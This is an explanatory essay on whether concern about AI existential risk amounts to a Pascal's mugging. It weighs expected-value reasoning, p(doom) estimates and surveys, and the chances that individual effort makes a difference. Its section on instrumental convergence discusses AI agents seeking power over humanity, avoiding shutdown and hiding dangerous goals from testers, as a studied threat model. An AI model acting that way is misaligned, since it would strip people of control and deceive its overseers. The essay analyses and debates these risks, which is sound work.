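# Is Concern about AI Existential Risk a Pascal's Mugging?

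## What is a Pascal's mugging, and why is AI risk called one?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. A stranger makes an incredible threat or promise, with stakes so large that they outweigh the tiny probability that the stranger is telling the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in an academic journal in 2009. Both men are known for warning that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Critics of that warning say the case for putting AI risk ahead of other problems relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number of lives, as the mugger's victim does.

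According to the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a Pascal's mugging requires a very small probability as well as very high stakes, but people sometimes apply the label to anything with high stakes. The label therefore fits AI risk only if the argument for concern also relies on a very small probability.

### Expected value and Pascal's wager

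The puzzle starts from a standard rule for making choices, which is to pick the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Hájek and Jackson illustrate this in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* with a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is half of $10 minus half of $1, or $4.50. Declining is worth nothing, so someone who follows the rule takes the bet.

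Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, applied this kind of calculation to religion. A person who lives as a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists, and loses only some finite pleasures if God does not. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so on Pascal's argument even someone who thinks God almost certainly doesn't exist should live as a believer.

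Pascal's argument relies on an infinite reward, but that infinity also undermines it. Hájek and Jackson describe someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to become a believer. That person has a one-half chance of an infinite reward, and half of infinity is still infinite. The same is true of someone who will convert only if they win a lottery with a million tickets. These plans have the same infinite expected value as simply believing, so the argument no longer singles out belief.

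A different objection, the many-gods reply, is that Pascal compared one God with no God, but there are many possible gods. Some of them might punish the followers of others, and one might even admit only atheists to heaven. Each possibility also has an infinite payoff and a probability above zero, so the infinite payoffs for and against believing in Pascal's God appear to cancel.

Neither difficulty rules out a wager with a very large finite prize. As Hájek and Jackson note, Pascal's real audience is finite, so some member of it gives God the lowest probability above zero. A large enough finite reward will outweigh even that person's doubts, and ordinary arithmetic still applies.

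### The threat and the promise

Yudkowsky's case uses a finite prize of this sort. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, a stranger demands five dollars. The stranger claims that we live in a simulation and to have magic powers from outside it, and threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if the victim doesn't pay.

The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is in up-arrow notation, which the mathematician Donald Knuth devised for writing enormous numbers briefly. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow step, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. That number has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow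 step, which makes the mugger's number far larger still.

Yudkowsky accepted that the mugger's claim is wildly improbable, but the difficulty is how improbable it is. He considered a reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) that halves with every extra bit of program length. Magic powers from outside a simulation take a long program to specify, so their prior is minute. But the prior depends only on the program's length, not on how long it runs or how much memory it needs, and a program that creates 3^^^^3 people can be hardly longer than one that creates 27.

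An extra arrow adds a few bits to the description and so lowers the prior by a modest factor. But going from one arrow to two raises the number of victims from 27 to 7.6 trillion, and a third arrow raises it to a tower of exponents too tall to write down. The stakes therefore grow much faster than the prior shrinks. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has characters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability gives a number that is, for all practical purposes, still 3^^^^3.

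He also argued that the many-gods reply is weaker here. It is easy to say that infinite payoffs cancel, since they are all the same size, but finite payoffs have to cancel exactly. If paying were even slightly more likely to save the 3^^^^3 people than to doom them, that difference would outweigh everything else the reasoner cared about.

Yudkowsky was worried about how to design an AI. A person can dismiss the mugger as ridiculous, but a machine programmed to maximise expected value over every hypothesis has no separate sense of the ridiculous, so threats like the mugger's might determine all its decisions. He considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but called this a hack, because a reasoner following that rule might conclude that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation than real galaxies. He would not pay the five dollars,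 but he could not state the principle that justified refusing, and he left the problem open for his readers. The post does not argue for worrying about AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky has since denied that such a catastrophe is improbable.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, presents the problem without the computer science. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres. He promises to bring back double its contents the next day, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal's sensible answer is that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less credible than a promise of 100.

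So the mugger offers happiness instead of money. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of happiness, and he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and would use them to deliver whatever he promised. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Multiplying the reward by the probability gives an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

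Here the mugger promises Pascal a reward for himself, whereas Yudkowsky's mugger made a threat. The mugging requires a victim who values each extra happy day as much as the last, has no aversion to risk, and names a fixed probability before hearing the offer. It does not depend on a theory of priors, such as one based on program length. Near the end, Pascal wonders whether infinities have confused him, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

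### Bounded utility and many muggers

One response to the mugging is to deny that value can grow without limit. If utility, the measure of how good an outcome is for the person choosing, has a ceiling, then past some point promising more days adds little value. Suppose Pascal's ceiling were the worth of a million happy days. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the best possible promise would be worth a ten-billionth of a day, so he would keep his wallet. Hájek and Jackson list Hardin and Joyce among those who hold that utility is bounded, and Fishburn, Nover and Hájek, and Russell and Isaacs among the defenders of unbounded utility. The drawback of a ceiling is clearest when utility stands for other people's lives, because close to the limit, saving another billion people counts for almost nothing.

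Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep expected value reasoning and revive the many-gods reply as "many muggers". In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a passer-by suggests that some other being from the Seventh Dimension might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. That is absurdly unlikely, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story. The mugger drew his attention to one remote possibility and left out the opposite one, and the two cancel when both are included in the calculation.

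The reply does not justify ignoring small probabilities in general. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal still counts the slight chance that a car journey worsens climate change, because he has evidence that driving is more likely to do harm than good. Cancellation requires symmetry between acting and not acting, and it is disputable whether the mugging has it. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which favours paying. Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger is lying. That seems right, but anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's arithmetic will require the two sides to balance exactly, and nobody can show that they do.

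Some philosophers instead treat probabilities below a threshold as zero, which is called probability discounting. Others accept fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed good, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better.

### The charge against AI risk

Critics object to expected-value reasoning that treats a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives as equal to saving 10²⁰ lives for certain. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes how this reasoning can lead people to stop caring about the probability of affecting the future, as long as it isn't absurdly small, because the future is so vast.

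If the evidence for an AI catastrophe is a chain of arguments, with no track record of similar events to check it against, critics can say that nobody knows whether it supports a probability of one in ten or one in a billion. Yet once trillions of future lives are counted, the recommendation is the same at either probability, so it no longer depends on how strong the evidence is. This is the flaw in paying the mugger, and the critics say concern about AI risk shares it.

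In *Pascal's Scams* (2012), the computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo defined such scams as movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. A 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion would justify nearly $1 million of effort. But Szabo argued that, outside lotteries, a low estimate almost always reflects information too poor to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion. At 1 in a billion, the same prize justifies $1 of effort. He added that human imagination and bias tend to push such estimates up, so better evidence will more often lower them. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, he confirmed in the comments that he was talking about "singularitarians", people who expect smarter-than-human machines to transform the world.

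Szabo's argument depends on his remark about bias, because not knowing which estimate is right does not by itself invalidate the calculation. Someone who thinks 1 in 1,000 and one in a billion equally plausible should act on the average, about 1 in 2,000, which still justifies nearly half a million dollars of effort. Szabo must also claim that the high estimate is probably a product of imagination, and settling that requires examining the quality of the particular arguments for it.

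Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, made the comparison more recently in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), on his site Pluralistic. He had shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow saw this as a version of Pascal's wager and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" He wrote that more than $1.4 trillion has already gone into the search for machine intelligence, and that no amount of unsuccessful spending would ever prove that the next trillion will fail too.

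The question is a good one for any wager on a remote possibility, but Doctorow's figure is for money spent on building AI, while Bengio was arguing for protection against it. Doctorow says he does not expect current techniques to produce intelligence at all, but he describes Bengio as very certain that superhuman AI is close, so for Bengio the probability is not tiny. The psychologist Steven Pinker distrusts the estimates themselves. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) cites the blogger Scott Alexander's odds of human extinction by AI, between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". This is close to Szabo's complaint, except that Pinker is objecting to a large probability.

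### Three places for a tiny probability

These critics do not all have the same probability in mind, and the people answering them often have another. Three quantities help to keep the dispute straight. The baseline risk, *p*, is the probability of an AI existential catastrophe if a given action is not taken; people often call it p(doom). The difference made, *d*, is the amount by which the action lowers that probability. The stakes, *V*, are the value lost in a catastrophe. Leaving aside what the action costs and any other effects it has,

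value of the action ≈ *d* × *V*.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers does a calculation of this form in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation counts only the people now alive, a little over eight billion. The 0.1% is a hypothetical value for *d*, and it implies only that *p* is at least 0.1%.

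That last condition applies generally, because an action cannot remove more risk than there is, so *d* can never exceed *p*. If the baseline risk were one in a billion, even a perfectly effective action would save only about eight of the people now living in expectation, and only an appeal to the far future could make the work look urgent. Doctorow's doubts about machine intelligence bear on the size of *p*.

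A large *p* does not imply a large *d*. Catastrophe might have a probability of one in five while a particular donation lowers it by one in ten billion, which is worth less than one expected life among those now living. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion of Szabo's essay, one commenter protested that Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, considered the risks quite probable and had rejected Pascalian appeals. Another replied that the institute's work would also have to be likely to avert those risks, which seemed incredible to them. Thornley (2026), in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, agrees with the second commenter that a tiny probability of making a difference is what makes a case a mugging, whatever the baseline risk. But Thornley thinks the charge fails, because one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is not that small.

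The remaining hiding place is inside *V*, which has two parts:

*V* = people now alive + (*q* × future people),

where *q* is the probability that those future people would have existed had there been no catastrophe. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a future containing 10²⁰ people. Multiplying the two adds 10¹⁴ people to the stakes, more than ten thousand times the number alive today. Almost all of *V* then rests on a possibility that will very probably never come about, even if *p* and *d* are both large. Gowers's sum has no such term in it.

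## Is the probability of an AI catastrophe tiny?

Concern about AI existential risk would be a Pascal's mugging if *p*, the baseline risk of an AI existential catastrophe, were as small as the chance that the mugger has magic powers. Any effort to reduce the risk would then have almost no chance of making a difference. People who work on the problem think *p* is far larger than that. Some critics think their estimates are wrong, and others think nobody is able to estimate *p*.

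### Yudkowsky's denial

Yudkowsky's answer builds on an earlier post about other subjects, *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2009). In it, he recalled saying that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake. Someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He often heard the same question about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them.

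He thought the question focused wrongly on the size of the payoff, since a bet with a large payoff can be sensible. He argued that Pascal's wager fails because the Christian God is very improbable and equally improbable gods would reward the opposite behaviour. In his view, people who hear of a large payoff take the argument for Pascal's and assume without checking that the probability is tiny. One commenter replied that an advocate who promises a thousand extra years of life without giving a probability invites the comparison. That seems fair, and it also applies to anyone who warns of human extinction without saying how likely they think it is.

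In 2013 Yudkowsky extended the point to existential risk, writing "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" on that subject. He argued that several coming technologies, including AI, could each determine humanity's future. He concluded that anyone whose project has only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome should be able to find another with a better chance of an equally large effect.

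People quote that sentence on its own, but it comes from the end of a LessWrong post about the physicist Enrico Fermi. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Fermi to take the idea seriously, but Fermi called it a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

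Yudkowsky thought Fermi's mistake was the ten per cent estimate, since nothing in the physics of the day made a chain reaction unlikely. He therefore didn't read the story as an argument for multiplying small probabilities by large impacts. He suspected that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply, and one in ten thousand if he had expected Rabi to object to that too. So someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities must also take care not to invent them. Yudkowsky singled out the habit of multiplying together the chances of every step an outcome requires without listing the other routes to the same outcome.

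The probability in the 2013 statement differs from *p* because a project can affect the fate of the world only if the danger is real and the project works. But *d* cannot exceed *p*, so anyone who thinks the whole effort has a fair chance of averting a catastrophe must think *p* is at least that large.

The denial is also less complete than it sounds. In the same paragraph Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could justify giving up even a tiny reduction in existential risk for work that does nothing towards a happy intergalactic civilisation. He saw no need to pursue tiny chances while medium-sized ones were available. His position therefore depends on medium-sized chances being available, and it would look much more Pascalian if they were not. In another exchange he gave a rough cut-off, saying that he does not take on long-term projects with a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving the world.

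### Current estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

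Other people have given figures for different events and periods. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects several from researchers who were not working for AI companies, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some of the highest and lowest.

| Who | Date | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | listed 2025 | "doom", loosely defined | none given | 99.9% |
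| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | reported 2026 | AI kills everyone | none given | about 80% |
| Paul Christiano | after leaving OpenAI in 2021 | "doom" | shortly after human-level AI | about 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneer | 2023 | AI destroys humanity | none given | 10% to 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | over 10% |
| Ozy Brennan, writer | 2026 | AI kills everyone | roughly ten years | perhaps 1% |
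| Yann LeCun, deep learning pioneer | listed 2025 | "doom", loosely defined | none given | under 0.01% |

For an article, Brennan asked people in AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, and they answered 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody argued that the chance was one in a sextillion but still mattered because the future was so large. Brennan thought they were overestimating, partly because people who talk mostly to one another can come to see 50% as moderate, and partly because AI had done best at software, the field its builders know best. Pressed for a number, Brennan still offered "maybe 1%", and pointed out that people reason about 1% chances all the time. About 1% of people have red hair. Many AI researchers give a percentage when asked whether their work might kill everyone on Earth, a question that would baffle an engineer developing malaria vaccines.

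People who volunteer an estimate may be unusually worried, so surveys are a better guide to opinion in the field. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers (Grace et al.). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

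The group repeated the survey in 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results. Alexander reports that over half the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. He adds that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talks began was 50.5%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes partly to self-selection.

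Answers also depend on how the question is asked. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not prominent among the worries AI researchers described in their own words. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and spend more time worrying about misinformation. But a probability given in a survey may not reflect a settled belief.

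In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events) estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their estimates varied widely, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion. One in a million is ten billion times larger than that, and the survey medians are at least 50,000 times larger still. LeCun is a partial exception, because his estimate of "under 0.01%" has no lower limit. Even 0.01% is below Yudkowsky's cut-off of 1 in 2,000, so by Yudkowsky's rule, someone who agreed with LeCun should work on something else. The two men disagree about the risk from AI, and neither needs an unusual decision theory to reach his conclusion.

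### "Big bang, low bar"

Some defenders of concern about AI think the risk would deserve attention even if *p* were much lower than these estimates. Huw Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm.

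Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it was aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Price argues that species-threatening AI should meet a far stricter standard and suggests commercial aviation as a guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. He treats that as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI.

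A low bar for taking a risk seriously puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss it. Price thinks they must meet the higher standard because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk is so much worse than wrongly investigating one, just as courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse. They have to consider how likely they are to be mistaken, though they don't have to prove beyond all doubt that AI is safe.

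Price himself points out a weakness in the rule, which he calls Pascal's mugging. If the required probability falls as the claimed disaster grows, anyone can lower it by claiming a bigger disaster, and the rule would forbid almost everything. Price grants that the objection is reasonable, and says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm. He thinks the problem does not arise for AI, because the claimed probabilities "are very far from tiny".

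That reply works only while the claimed probabilities are credible. A better defence of the low bar is that Price's disaster has a fixed size. The mugger can add another arrow to his number whenever he likes, but about eight billion people are alive whatever anyone says about AI. Without counting the far future, Price's limit of 1 in 10 million gives an expected loss of 800 deaths, a kind of figure safety regulators routinely deal with.

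### Pinker and Alexander on the scenarios

Steven Pinker rejects the scenarios behind the probability estimates. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but repeated that most of the "doomer scenarios" are preposterous. His first example was an AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes human bodies as raw material. In November he criticized *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

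The probability *p* covers every way a catastrophe could happen, so it can be much higher than the probability of any one scenario. A detailed scenario is improbable because every added detail must also come true. Someone could give the events of *AI 2027* a one-in-a-million chance and still put *p* at 10%. Even if the scenarios Pinker rejects are preposterous, to conclude that *p* is tiny he needs an argument that also covers the scenarios nobody has written down.

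Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, however clever it is. In his view, people who fear AI mistakenly treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. Abilities also tend to improve together. The models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training. Alexander pointed out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy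 to two. GPT-4 could do it, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander is more convincing on whether AI will keep improving. His reply to the point about experiment is weaker, since a machine that must test its ideas in the physical world may need time and equipment that people can deny it. Neither man's argument about intelligence establishes what a more intelligent machine would try to do. Robbins, who scored the exchange, noted that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. In a Pascal's mugging, the mugger and a sensible victim would not agree about what to do.

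### The argument from power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes up the question of what such a machine would try to do. Many people expect advanced AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. The philosopher David Thorstad starts from a version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises:

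1. Building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, whose goals suit their makers, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

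Thorstad disputes that instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. He argues that an agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

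Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open treasure chests. But such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and he doubts that the errors become catastrophic in systems with a broad grasp of human values. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it said no and gave sound moral reasons. This is weak evidence, as his discussion makes clear, because a system with dangerous goals would have good reason to hide them.

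His criticism of the mathematics is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards, keeping options open is at least as good as closing them off. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If we assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 at random to shutdown and the two states in the room, shutdown gets the 3 only a third of the time, so the agent does better by staying on two times in three.

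Thorstad replies by adding another door, to a place called Dreamland, where an agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has a hundred states, the best reward will usually be there, so by the same counting most agents would enter and never leave. Either adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents want. He adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seeking permanent control of humanity.

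Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim they need. He does not say that the claim is false or give it a probability. Someone he persuades should lower their estimate of *p*, and Carlsmith's premises can be used to estimate roughly how far. In Carlsmith's own version, the probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the six probabilities can be multiplied. If each is 80%, the product is about 26%. Cutting the third and fourth to 1% and keeping the others at 80% lowers it to about 1 in 24,000, well below Yudkowsky's cut-off. The six would have to average about 1 in 460 for the product to match the odds that Pascal gave the mugger. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about such calculations.

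### Unfounded or tiny?

Another objection is that these numbers have no proper basis. No one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and Pinker dismisses such odds as moods with decimal points, meaning that they don't measure anything. The estimates give him some support, since well-informed people looking at much the same evidence have produced figures from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and they often mean different things by "doom".

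Price answers that the lack of objective probabilities is a matter of degree. Nobody had run large trials of the space shuttle either, yet someone had to decide whether to launch it. NASA's engineers put the risk of disaster at about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher than management's target. He argues that doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and that rough expert judgement is the only guide available. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also defends using subjective estimates to inform policy, while accepting that no objective probability is available.

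This answer justifies using rough estimates, but not treating them as measurements. A government might reasonably fund research and require safety tests based on a contested 5% estimate, but still want firmer evidence before banning a technology outright.

Saying that estimates of *p* are unfounded is also different from saying that *p* is tiny. The victim of a Pascal's mugging is confident that the threat is false and pays anyway. Someone who thinks nobody knows *p* can't be that confident, because an estimate of one in a billion, or of "under 0.01%", is also subjective and no more justified than one in ten. If the estimates are worthless, the case for concern may fail for lack of evidence, as many ordinary arguments do, but that doesn't make it a Pascal's mugging.

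The charge can come back if a defender responds to doubts about *p* by saying that the stakes are so high that the number doesn't matter. Pascal himself argued this way. He began with even odds that God exists, but the infinite reward made the odds irrelevant to his conclusion. So a fair test of any argument about AI risk is whether its conclusion changes as *p* falls. Counting only people now alive, a *p* of 10% means 800 million expected deaths, one in a million means 8,000, and one in 10 quadrillion means less than a millionth of a death.

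## Is the chance that one person or donor makes a difference tiny?

Someone who accepts that the baseline risk, *p*, is as high as 10% may still doubt that anything they do will change it. Their doubt is about *d*, the amount by which an action lowers the probability of catastrophe. If *d* is small enough, a donor who gives to AI safety because the stakes are high is in much the same position as the mugger's victim, even if *p* is large.

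### God's coin

The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrated this with a story in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

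The answer gives no reason to hand over the wallet. Although *p* is one half in the story, *d* is only half of one in a bajillion, since the coin might have landed heads anyway. So if people worry that they are being mugged into AI safety work, telling them that p(doom) is high doesn't address their worry.

One commenter replied that these arguments are usually about what a government or a whole society should do, and that people assume a society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough for governments, but thought it far too doubtful to leave unstated when the argument is about individuals. If a treaty lowered the risk from 10% to 5%, *d* would be 5 percentage points, which is too large to be Pascalian. For a person who writes one letter in support of the treaty, *d* is much smaller.

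Thornley thinks an individual's chance is large enough because the outcome is still undecided and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and chief executives who will influence it most. This is a weak argument for a large *d*. If everyone has 200 acquaintances, one person could in principle reach 1.6 billion people in four steps, so a president is also within reach of a vast number of others who want something different. The argument does make one in a bajillion look far too low, which is all that Thornley claims. However, a commenter who works in AI safety wrote under Ozy Brennan's essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that the best case for the mugging charge was that a typical person's influence on the risk is vanishingly small.

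### Adding up small contributions

Another reply is that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. A commenter on Thornley's post changed the story so that a huge number of people each receive the offer, and each wallet buys a separate small share of the rescue. Everyone goes to heaven if they all pay, but they may all go to hell if they all refuse because their own share is so small.

Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety together cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. Each person's equal share of that reduction is one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the group saves 80 million lives in expectation and each member saves 8,000, not counting future generations.

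The same calculation applies to donors. If employing those 10,000 people for long enough costs $20 billion, a donor who gives $1,000 lowers the risk by one in two billion. That change is tiny, but it saves four lives in expectation, at $250 per life.

Gowers faced a real decision of this kind when Jacob Tsimerman asked him to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and it led him to calculate that a 0.1% reduction would save over eight million expected lives. Tsimerman had announced immediately after winning a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do more good than better mathematical theory, but he thinks the problem needs everyone who can help. If 1,000 mathematicians shared the 0.1% equally, each would again account for a one-in-a-million reduction.

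These calculations assume a reduction in risk that nobody has shown to be achievable. They also divide the total equally among people, although the first hundred researchers may do much more than the last hundred. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know what one more person would add, which could be well below the average.

The most important assumption for the mugging charge is that the work has a reasonable chance of succeeding. A contributor's *d* can be small because many people share the work or because the whole project is almost certainly useless. Adding people together helps only in the first case. In the worked example, the one-percentage-point reduction might stand for a 20% chance that the research lowers the risk by five percentage points. If that chance were one in a billion instead, all 10,000 people together would save less than half a life in expectation. Similarly,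 in Thornley's original story, handing more wallets to the same liar would not help.

### Elections, engines and asteroids

People accept long odds when they vote or campaign. Robert Wiblin, a writer on effective altruism, compared elections with existential risk in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012). He estimated that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. People may think volunteering is a waste of time, but Wiblin had never heard anyone reject it simply because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

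He guessed that a talented person who spent a career trying to avert a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only ten to a hundred times smaller. That puts *d* between one in a million and one in a billion, or between 8,000 and eight expected lives saved among people now alive. Wiblin saw no point between the two cases at which people should stop trusting expected value. He added that a minimum probability would have an odd result, since it could rule out a project for an individual but not for a group of 100.

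Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, has collected other examples from safety engineering. An airliner's engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots practise for it in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. The chance of a planet-killing asteroid is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers look for them. Lewis therefore suggests not calling a probability Pascalian if it is at least one in a million.

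The $1,000 donation falls far below that line, but so do many sensible precautions if we divide them finely enough. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking has about an eight in a million chance of causing serious injury. Under a rule that ignored risks below one in 100,000, no one would ever have to look, even though the risk from 70 years of daily crossings would be nearly 20%. Lewis proposes that a risk should count if it reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions. The donation passes that test as part of a $20 billion effort, provided the effort works.

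The comparison is weaker when nobody can measure the effect. Election analysts have vote totals and records of close results, and airlines can count engine failures over millions of flights. Another commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that cancer researchers see new treatments arrive every year, whereas it is hard to know whether AI safety work has made any difference. A researcher might find that a method makes a model behave better in tests and still not know how much that lowers *p*.

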